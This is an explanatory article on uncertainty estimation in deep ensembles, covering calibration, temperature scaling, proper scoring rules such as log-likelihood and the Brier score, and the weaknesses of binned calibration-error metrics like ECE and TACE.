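# In-domain uncertainty and deep ensembles: measurement errors and the limits of snapshot ensembles

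## What in-domain uncertainty, ensembles and modes are

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that each make a prediction for the same input, together with a rule for combining the predictions, usually a plain average. Researchers have built ensembles of neural networks for decades, at first mainly to reduce errors. Since about 2017 they have also used them to get better probabilities. Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, and people act on it. For example, a clinic might accept a diagnosis with a probability of 95% and send one with 60% to a doctor. This fails if the diagnoses given 95% are right only 80% of the time.

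### Probabilities from one network

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph its last layer produces three unrestricted numbers, the logits: say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

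Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The predicted class is cat, and the network's confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.67. Only the gaps between logits matter, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

Softmax outputs always add up to one, but they match how often the network is right only if the network is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A calibrated network isn't necessarily accurate. If the three animals are equally common, a classifier that outputs one third for each of them on every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help tell the animals apart.

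Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, distinguish two settings. In-domain uncertainty concerns new data from the same distribution as the training data, which in the example means more photographs of cats, dogs and foxes from the same kind of source. On these data the network should give reliable probabilities, and in particular it should not be highly confident in its mistakes. Out-of-domain data, such as blurred or rotated images, images that an attacker has altered to cause errors, or pictures from another dataset, come from a different distribution. There the network should be robust to such changes and less confident than it is in-domain. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence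 about the other.

Even in-domain, a probability of 0.67 can have very different causes. The photograph may show a blurry animal at dusk that a third of human labellers would call something other than a cat, in which case 0.67 is the right answer. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels or overlap between the classes, is called aleatoric. Alternatively, the training set may have held so few cats of this breed that several different rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers here. This kind, which comes from not knowing which model is right, is called epistemic. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, someone who knew the true label probabilities exactly would still face aleatoric uncertainty but would have no epistemic uncertainty. More training data of the same sort should reduce the epistemic part but not the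 aleatoric part.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful, but where the line falls depends on what one chooses to measure. A second photograph of the same animal in daylight, for example, would remove much of the "irreducible" noise. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticise it more strongly. They argue that researchers use the two words for far more than two quantities, and that the most popular formula for the epistemic part only estimates, sometimes very poorly, how much uncertainty further data would remove. In an ensemble, this estimate comes from how much the members differ, so its quality is limited by the choice of members.

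### Averaging over sets of weights

A member is one network, or more exactly one set of weights, since the members usually share an architecture. Suppose three members look at the same photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Member B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Member C | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The ensemble still predicts cat, but because B disagrees, its confidence is only 0.49, well below that of A or C alone. If B and C were copies of A, the average would return to 0.67, and computing three predictions would give the same result as computing one. Near-copies are almost as bad and are harder to spot.

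In general, with $K$ members the ensemble's probability for class $y$ given input $x$ is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x, \omega_k), \qquad \omega_k \sim q(\omega)$$

where $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th set of weights and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the weights. What the formula averages is probabilities. Averaging logits gives somewhat different confidences, and averaging the weights themselves produces one new network, which may be a bad one. Ashukha and colleagues use this formula to put a wide range of methods on a common footing: the methods differ in $q$, and the rest is the same. Each typically needs $K$ passes through a network to make a prediction, so at prediction time their costs are comparable. Their training costs are not.

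The deep ensemble is the simplest case. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers already qualifies.
2. Give each of $M$ networks its own random initial weights, and train each on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order. They suggest $M = 5$. The networks do not interact, so they can train in parallel.
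3. Average the predicted probabilities with equal weights.

They also proposed adversarial training, which adds training inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. They marked it as optional, and later work often leaves it out. Every member trains on the same data. An older technique, bagging, instead trains each member on a random resample of the training set so that the members differ. But a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, while random initialisation and shuffling made the members differ enough. In the formula, $q$ then puts probability $1/M$ on each of the $M$ trained networks.

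A snapshot ensemble also has a $q$ made of spikes, but they all lie on one training trajectory, the sequence of weights that a network passes through as it trains. *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) saves the weights at several low points of the loss during a single run. Other methods spread $q$ around one solution. For example, variational inference gives each weight a bell curve and learns its centre and width, and each draw of weights from these curves is a member. Dropout switches off neurons at random, and each pattern of missing neurons acts as a member.

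Several of these methods come from Bayesian statistics, which offers a principled choice of $q$, called the posterior. The prior is how plausible each setting of the weights is before seeing any data. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the observed training labels, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a network has only three possible settings, all equally plausible under the prior. If two of them give the training labels a probability of 0.02 and the third gives 0.01, their posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all three, weighted by these probabilities. A real network has millions of continuous weights, so the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Practical Bayesian methods therefore use a manageable approximation to the posterior. Ordinary training is the crudest approximation,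 since it uses only a single setting.

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the family is right and averages only because the data haven't settled which one, whereas an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reply that this does not describe deep ensembles. The members share one architecture and differ only in the training run, so they should settle on one explanation as data accumulate, just as the posterior does. They also point out that the aim is an accurate average, which does not require representing the posterior faithfully. If two settings of the weights both fit the data well but compute nearly the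 same function, the second adds little to the average. This is the reason to care about modes, whether or not the method is called Bayesian.

### Basins and modes

The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a terrain, where each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is the height. The terrain has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so the picture of hills and valleys is only a rough guide, but training does amount to moving downhill. If the loss is chosen to be the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant, the posterior is high where the loss is low.

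A basin is a connected region of weights with low loss, where the loss also stays low along the straight line between any two trained networks in the region. For networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the points on this line are $(1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2$, with $\lambda$ going from 0 to 1. If the loss rises in the middle, a barrier separates the two networks and they are in different basins.

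The line has to be straight because, if any low-loss path were enough, practically all solutions would share one basin and the term would not distinguish between them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found that the loss is high along the straight line between independently trained networks, but that a curved or bent path between them, sometimes with only a single bend, can keep it low. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) formally defines a basin as a convex set of weight settings, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with conditions on the loss inside the set and at its edge. Inside the set, the loss must stay, on average, within a small amount ε of its mean. At the edge, a random nudge of size about δ must raise the expected loss to at least 2ε above that mean, and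 so must a random step of similar size straight outwards.

The literature uses "mode" in two ways. In statistics a mode is a peak of a distribution. Accordingly, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, apply the word to any set of weights that minimises the loss, and each such mode sits in its basin. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, use it for a unique function, so two sets of weights that give the same output for every input are one mode, however far apart they lie. Their usage is better for judging an ensemble, because an ensemble averages only outputs. In practice it needs some tolerance, because two networks that differ on one photograph in a million are strictly different functions, but nobody would count them as two solutions.

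An ensemble that "misses modes" lacks some of the distinct solutions that fit the training data. One solution might tell foxes from dogs mainly by the ears, another mainly by the colour of the coat. Both do well on the training photographs, but they disagree on a fox with a grey coat. An ensemble made only of ear-based networks has missed the coat-based mode. In work on generative models, the phrase roughly means missing clusters of data points, as when an image generator never produces some kinds of picture. Here it refers only to missing solutions, and every member of the ensemble may have trained on every kind of photograph.

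Modes can't be counted by measuring how far apart the members' weights are, because weights can change while the function stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the ways this can happen. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU), and has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. Doubling the first and halving the second, to 4 and 1.5, moves the network a distance of 2.5 in weight space but changes no output. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, so all of the roughly 10^89 orderings of a 64-neuron layer compute the same function.

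A barrier between two networks does not prove that they compute different functions either. According to the permutation hypothesis, which Lion and colleagues discuss, the barriers between independently trained networks disappear if the networks are wide enough and their neurons are suitably reordered. Reordering does not change the function each network computes. If the hypothesis is right, a barrier may reflect the order of the neurons more than what the networks compute. Equal performance also does not show whether two networks make the same predictions. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the test photographs may make identical mistakes, or they may err on entirely separate photographs and so disagree on 20% of them. The only way to find out is to compare their predictions.

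Anyone who builds an ensemble has to choose how to obtain its $K$ members. Training $K$ networks separately takes $K$ training runs. A snapshot ensemble gets all $K$ members from one run, and sampling from a bell curve around a single solution gives as many members as one likes. Each method produces $K$ sets of probabilities and an average that looks much like the others. Deciding which average to trust requires a score for probabilities that ranks methods fairly, and a test for whether the $K$ members are really $K$ solutions or a few solutions counted several times.

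## Scoring predicted probabilities fairly

A test set gives one label for each image, not the true probability of each class. A score for predicted probabilities therefore has to compare them with single labels and average over many images. The two most common scores are the log-likelihood and the Brier score.

### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i^*$, the log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

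$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}, \qquad p_i = \hat p(y_i^* \mid x_i)$$

The log-likelihood is never above zero, and higher is better. Many papers flip the sign and report the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. This is the same as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For the photograph in the previous section, the three-member ensemble gave cat 0.49 and dog 0.41, while Member A alone gave them 0.67 and 0.24. If the animal is a cat, the negative log-likelihood is 0.71 for the ensemble and 0.40 for A. If it is a dog, the figures are 0.89 and 1.43. The penalty has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the true class has a predicted probability of 0.01, and 9.2 when the probability is 0.0001.

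The Brier score looks at all $C$ classes. It writes the label as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and averages the squared differences from the predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\mathbb{I}[y_i^* = c]-\hat p(c \mid x_i)\right)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If the photograph shows a cat, the ensemble's score is (0.51² + 0.41² + 0.10²)/3, or 0.146. No squared difference can exceed 1, so a confident mistake can raise the score by only a limited amount. Some papers don't divide by $C$, which makes their Brier scores 100 times larger on a dataset with 100 classes.

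Both scores are strictly proper. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines this using $\ell(p,q)$, the expected loss when a model predicts probabilities $p$ and the labels follow the distribution $q$. The loss is proper if $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$.

Suppose there are only two classes, and 80% of a group of similar images are cats. If a model assigns probability $p$ to cat for these images, its expected Brier score is $0.8(1-p)^2 + 0.2p^2$, which equals $(p-0.8)^2 + 0.16$ and is smallest at $p = 0.8$. Its expected negative log-likelihood, $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$, also has its only minimum there. The average probability of the true label would not work as a score because it rewards overconfidence. It is 0.68 at $p = 0.8$ and reaches its maximum of 0.80 at $p = 1$.

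### How temperature can reverse a ranking

A proper scoring rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but that doesn't determine how two imperfect models should rank. Suppose model A gives its predicted class a probability of 0.80 on every image of a two-class test and is right 80% of the time, while model B always gives 0.99 and is right 88% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
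|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 88% | 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.118 |
| Model B at temperature 2.31 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.367 | 0.106 |

A has a better log-likelihood than B, although B makes far fewer mistakes. Nearly all of B's loss, 0.553 out of 0.561, comes from the 12% of images that it misclassifies with 0.99 confidence.

Temperature scaling repairs this kind of fault. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

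$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{z(x)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.51, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes stays the same, so a single network keeps its accuracy. A temperature of 2.31 reduces the gap between model B's two logits from 4.60 to 1.99, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Model A is calibrated, so its best temperature is 1 and its score stays at 0.500. With each model at its best temperature, B scores clearly better than A.

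The Brier score ranks B first even before temperature scaling, because it penalizes confident mistakes less severely. But it also depends on temperature. If B were right only 82% of the time, its score would be 0.18 before scaling, worse than A's 0.16, and 0.15 after scaling.

A network's best temperature depends heavily on how long and how hard it has trained. Berta and colleagues explain that once a network separates the training classes well, it can typically lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence is too high on new images. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the best temperature kept rising with further training on a version of the image set CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels. Ensembles tend to start closer to their best temperature than single networks do. Ashukha and colleagues still found $T = 1$ suboptimal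 for ensembles, and warned that comparing log-likelihoods at suboptimal temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. They propose comparing calibrated log-likelihoods instead, meaning log-likelihoods at the optimal temperature.

### Fitting the temperature without spoiling the comparison

Fitting a temperature takes labelled images that the network has not trained on. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the small-image benchmarks used in most of these experiments, each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, but no separate validation set. Many researchers therefore hold out part of the training data. A method tested this way may look worse than one trained on the full set only because its networks learned from fewer images. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, held out 5,000 images and noted that their results were slightly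 worse than those of the original papers.

The size of the held-out set also matters. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) varied it on four tasks with images, graphs, tables and news texts. Large held-out sets made the models worse by shrinking the training set, while very small ones gave unstable temperatures. In most configurations, holding out 1–5% of the data worked best. Results from a paper that holds out 2% are therefore not fairly comparable with results from one that holds out 20%.

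The alternative is to take the images from the test set, which leaves training untouched. A single split into a fitting part and a scoring part gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisy one, because fewer images count towards the score and the result depends on the split. To reduce the noise, Ashukha and colleagues use a procedure they call test-time cross-validation:

1. Split the test set at random into two equal halves.
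2. Find the temperature that maximises the log-likelihood on the first half.
3. Score the second half at that temperature.
4. Swap the halves, fitting on the second and scoring the first.
5. Do this for five random splits in total and average the results.

The temperature used to score an image is always fitted on other images. On CIFAR, each fit uses 5,000 images to choose this one number, so there is little risk of overfitting. The same procedure works for the Brier score.

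### Rankings that changed

Ashukha and colleagues (2020) found their clearest reversal on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They added test-time augmentation to deep ensembles of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, so that each member predicted from its own randomly cropped and sometimes mirrored copy of the image instead of the central crop. Augmentation improved accuracy but worsened the usual metric, the log-likelihood at $T = 1$. After temperature scaling, augmentation improved the log-likelihood too, lowering the negative log-likelihood from 0.805 to 0.793 with 10 members and from 0.788 to 0.739 with 50.

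Augmentation did not help ensembles of every size. With five members, it worsened even the calibrated score, from 0.823 to 0.855, perhaps because five predictions are too few to average out the effects of random cropping. The extreme crops conventional on ImageNet caused the loss of calibration. Milder crops avoided it, but Ashukha and colleagues point out that the extreme crops can give much better results with a fitted temperature.

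Temperature scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage that several Bayesian methods had over a single ordinary network, including dropout, variational inference and the K-FAC Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around a trained solution using the curvature of the loss. Part of that advantage had come from a better temperature, which a single network can get by fitting one number. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet164, the single network had a calibrated negative log-likelihood of 0.144, while variational inference and K-FAC Laplace both had 0.146 with ten samples of the weights. A deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.107. But with VGG16, an older architecture, variational inference kept a clear lead, with 0.184 against 0.223 for the single network.

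The problem goes beyond ensembles. Ranjan and colleagues found that rankings reversed on image, text, tabular and graph data, most strongly where many labels were wrong. On satellite images, the ranking of two learning-rate schedules at epoch 50 reversed once each network was scaled with its best temperature. Averaging can also reverse rankings, including rankings by error rate, which temperature scaling of a single network does not change. On CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, single networks had their lowest error at around epoch 5, while ensembles of networks whose weights had been averaged over training had their lowest error at around epoch 60. Choosing the best single networks before combining them would therefore mean stopping training far too early.

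### What the calibrated log-likelihood measures

The expected value of any proper loss splits into two parts. To see how, group together all the images for which a model outputs the same probabilities, and count how often each class really occurs among them. The calibration error is the gap between the outputs and these frequencies. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the model output the frequencies themselves. Berta and colleagues write this as

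$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d_\ell(f(X),C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e_\ell(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$$

where $f(X)$ is the model's output, $Y$ the label and $C$ the frequencies. For the log-likelihood, $d_\ell$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $e_\ell$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label remains. For the Brier score they are the squared distance and the Gini index.

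The decomposition is old, but Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error equals the lowest loss achievable by replacing each output value with another, without changing the model. In the example, model B's loss is lowest when every 0.99 is replaced with 0.88. This reduces the loss from 0.561 to 0.367, so B has a refinement error of 0.367 and a calibration error of 0.194. Model A has a refinement error of 0.500 and no calibration error. B therefore separates the classes better than A, although its probabilities are less well calibrated.

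Temperature scaling is a simple kind of relabelling, so the negative calibrated log-likelihood is an estimate of the refinement error. The estimate tends to be too high because a single temperature can only soften all the outputs or sharpen them all. Suppose a network is right on 88% of the images where its confidence is 0.99 and on 75% of those where its confidence is 0.60. No single temperature can both soften the overconfident predictions and sharpen the underconfident ones, so some calibration error stays in the score.

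The calibration error left after fitting a single temperature can be small. Wu and Gales gave ensembles six temperatures, one for each range of confidence. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, a single temperature lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.623 to 0.612, and six lowered it to 0.610. Berta and colleagues prove that one temperature removes the calibration error entirely in an idealised case with a linear classifier and two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution.

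They also use the estimate during training. Calibration and refinement usually peak at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is optimal for neither. Choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss *after* temperature scaling gave lower test losses on three image datasets and on most of the larger tabular ones. Results on small tabular datasets were noisy.

The split also helps to explain the awkwardly strong correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested. The correlation was above 0.86 for the log-likelihood and above 0.95 for the calibrated log-likelihood. Refinement and accuracy both depend on how well a model tells the classes apart. Scaling removes most of the loss that has little to do with that ability, so it should raise the correlation. At 0.95, a linear function of accuracy would account for about 90%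 of the variation in the score.

Calibrated log-likelihood is supposed to measure uncertainty, but a method may score best on it mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, and ranking methods by accuracy alone would often give much the same order. Papers should therefore always report accuracy alongside it, and a better score is evidence of better uncertainty estimates only to the extent that accuracy doesn't explain it.

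Two calibrated classifiers with the same accuracy are not always interchangeable. If both are right 80% of the time, one might give its prediction a probability of 0.80 on every image, while the other gives 0.95 on half of the images and 0.65 on the rest, and is right at those rates. Their negative log-likelihoods are 0.500 and 0.423. The second is much more useful to a clinic that accepts diagnoses at 95% and sends the others to a doctor, but accuracy does not show this.

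For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, K-FAC Laplace with ten samples had practically the same error as the single network (5.82% against 5.83%) but a lower calibrated negative log-likelihood (0.201 against 0.223).

### Calibrating the members or the average

The temperature can be applied to each member of an ensemble before averaging, or to the averaged prediction. Calibrating each member before averaging generally leaves the ensemble underconfident, because the ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members and is lower whenever they disagree about the most likely class. In the photograph example, the members' average confidence is 0.66, but the ensemble's is only 0.49.

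Wu and Gales proved that if an ensemble's members are calibrated, in the basic sense that average confidence equals accuracy, then the ensemble's average confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. So if averaging makes the ensemble more accurate than its average member, as it is meant to, the ensemble must be underconfident.

In 2021, Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared four options: no scaling, a separate temperature for each member before averaging, one shared temperature for all members before averaging, and one temperature applied to the averaged prediction. They worked mostly with very small training sets, but also ran a test on the full CIFAR-100 training set. Its Brier scores are not divided by the number of classes:

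| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of the unscaled networks | 78.4% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members before averaging improved each of them but made the ensemble worse than not calibrating at all. The uncalibrated members were overconfident, and averaging cancelled most of that overconfidence. Averaging calibrated members made the ensemble underconfident.

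In the experiments with small training sets, applying a shared temperature to the members before averaging did about as well as scaling the average. The fitted temperature left each member slightly overconfident, and averaging then roughly cancelled that overconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery recommend scaling the average because it is slightly simpler. Unlike scaling before averaging, it also cannot change the predicted class. It can be applied without logits by raising each averaged probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

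Fredsgaard and Schmidt reached a similar conclusion on their four tasks in 2025. They found a shared temperature preferable to separate ones, though the gains were often modest, and for a small graph network it could make calibration worse. Fitting a temperature for the whole ensemble requires images on which no member has trained. Ordinary cross-validation leaves no such images, because each member holds out a different part of the data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest letting neighbouring members share half of their held-out images. Every image is then used to train some members, and the temperature can be fitted on pairs of members instead of the full ensemble. This helped on some tasks when the held-out share was large, but otherwise a small held-out set common to all members usually did better.

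Scores also depend on which measure the temperature is fitted to minimise. Wu and Gales minimised the expected calibration error, a binned measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. For one ensemble of DenseNets, another image architecture, this lowered the calibration error but raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature on the log-likelihood avoids this conflict.

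### When nobody recalibrates

One objection to the calibrated log-likelihood is that it scores models after temperature scaling, while many users take a trained model's softmax outputs without rescaling them. For these users, model B's loss is 0.561 and A is the better choice. The clinic that accepts diagnoses made with at least 95% confidence would accept all of B's diagnoses, 12% of which would be wrong. If it used A, it would send every case to a doctor.

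Fitting the temperature, a single number, takes little compute and no retraining, so it is worth doing for anyone with spare labelled images from the right distribution. Not everyone has them, and the training images are no substitute. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on training images, with various kinds of augmentation, and got no satisfactory results.

The objection is a good reason to report both scores, but the uncalibrated score is still unsuitable for comparing methods because it mixes the quality of the members with an accident of training. The difference between the two scores estimates the calibration error, which is how much worse the score is without temperature scaling. In the CIFAR-100 results above, this difference is 0.10 for a single network (1.17 against 1.07) and only 0.012 for the ensemble (0.782 against 0.770). Someone who will never recalibrate therefore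 has an extra reason to prefer a deep ensemble. Its lead over a single network is 0.39 without scaling and 0.30 with it, so about a quarter of the unscaled lead comes from better calibration.

Developers can also reduce the need for temperature scaling by changing how they train the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt stopped all members together when the ensemble's validation loss stopped improving, instead of stopping each member at its own best point. The members trained for longer and were generally less well calibrated individually, but the ensemble had lower error and loss. Temperature scaling then brought no significant benefit.

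## Metrics that rank methods wrongly

Log-likelihood and the Brier score each combine several qualities in one number. Many papers therefore add metrics meant to isolate one quality, such as calibration or how well low confidence predicts mistakes. A typical recent example is *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that may decline to answer, which reports a binned calibration error, an error-detection score and an area under a risk-coverage curve alongside the two proper scores. Such metrics can help a developer understand one model, but most of them give misleading rankings when researchers use them to compare several.

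### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test images into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. With $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ images, it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{conf}(B_m)=\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m}\max_c \hat p(c\mid x_i)$$

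$\mathrm{conf}$ uses the probability of the predicted class. Ashukha and colleagues' printed formula uses the true label's probability instead, which doesn't match their description of the metric.

Suppose a network classifies ten photographs, and its predictions fall into two bins, with confidence below or above 0.75. The lower bin has confidences of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the network is wrong on the 0.55. The upper bin has confidences of 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and the network is wrong on the 0.80 and one of the 0.90s.

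| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 6 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.233 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.233, or 0.19. With the same network and a single bin, it would be 0.09, because the underconfidence on the lower four images would cancel part of the overconfidence on the other six. With a separate bin for each image, it would be 0.36, because each confidence would be compared with an accuracy of either 0 or 1.

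Small bins also make the score too high on average. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns a confidence of 0.80 to all 20 images in a bin, it should be right on 16 of them, but it will often be right on 15 or 18, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.07. With 2,000 images, the average gap is 0.007. Because the formula takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves for a squared version of the metric that binning always causes such a bias, which becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of images. But wide bins hide miscalibration, as the single bin did above.

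The bias affects rankings mainly because it differs between models. With 10,000 test images in 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated network with confidences all close to 0.80 has an ECE of about 0.012 by chance alone, while a perfectly calibrated network with confidences all close to 0.99 has an ECE of about 0.003. The more accurate network therefore wrongly appears four times better calibrated.

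A model can even reach a perfect score without using its input, like the classifier from the first section that always answers one third. A good network can also reach a perfect score by discarding the differences in confidence between images. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that giving every prediction the overall accuracy as its confidence yields an ECE of zero, although these confidences no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

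*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a tiny change in a model's outputs greatly increases its calibration error. Half of the inputs are of one type, which always belongs to class 0, and the rest are of a second type, which always belongs to class 1. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on every input has no calibration error. If its outputs change to 0.49 for the first type and 0.51 for the second, it classifies every input correctly, but its calibration error rises to 0.49.

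### The thresholded adaptive version

The thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE), introduced in 2019, fixes some of these faults. It uses the predicted probabilities of all classes instead of only the top class, ignores probabilities below a chosen threshold, and sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.

Ashukha and colleagues tested TACE in 2020 on ensembles of VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, with every method at its best temperature. The methods' ranking changed with the threshold and the number of bins, so a researcher could get a different winner by changing a setting unrelated to the models. They accept TACE for studying one model's calibration but reject it for comparing models.

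The threshold probably has so much influence because most of the probabilities are tiny. The CIFAR-100 test set yields a million predicted probabilities, with an average of 0.01. If the threshold is very low, the score mostly reflects near-zero probabilities, where the gaps can hardly be large. A higher threshold keeps fewer predictions from a confident method than from a hesitant one, so the two methods are scored on different sets of predictions.

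### The case for calibration error, and better estimators

Calibration error measures how far users can trust the probabilities as they stand, which the calibrated log-likelihood by design does not. It's easy to interpret, and its defenders argue that its theoretical faults rarely matter in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues built a version that removes the metric's sudden jumps by adding random noise to the logits. On pretrained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave nearly the same results as ordinary binned ECE. The jumps occur when a network gives exactly the same output for many different images, which real networks almost never do.

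That is good evidence against the claim that published ECE values are brittle, but it doesn't address the other objections. A model that gives every prediction the same confidence can still have a calibration error of zero, and small differences between models can still come from bias.

Newer estimators reduce the bias. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins. It splits the test data into five parts, fits a correction to the model's probabilities on four, and checks it on the fifth. For two classes, the method only needs the correction to show whether each probability is too high or too low. Take the model from the previous section that always gives 0.99 and is right 88% of the time. The correction lowers the 0.99, so each right answer contributes 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.99 − 0 = 0.99. The average is 0.88 × (−0.01) + 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.11, which is the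 gap between 0.99 and 0.88. If the correction moves some probabilities in the wrong direction, those predictions lower the estimate, so on average the method can understate the calibration error but never overstate it.

Berta, Braun and colleagues tested estimators against a known true error by taking real classifiers' predictions on tabular data and drawing new labels from probabilities they had set. For 176 two-class models, the median true error was 0.012, about the size of the chance error calculated above. Most estimators that fit and score on the same data, as binning does, overestimated the error on 69–98% of the draws. The new method and its variants did so on 13–34%. With more than two classes, the new method was the most accurate of the five estimators tested, although it typically recovered only about 70% of the true error.

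Two results from the same benchmark favour binning. For two-class models, ordinary ECE with 15 bins holding equal numbers of predictions was statistically tied with the new method in accuracy. The estimators that fit and score on the same data were also better than the new method at ranking the eight models for each dataset. A consistent upward bias has little effect on a ranking if it is similar for all the models. The benchmark didn't include image networks or deep ensembles, so we can't tell from it how often this happens with them.

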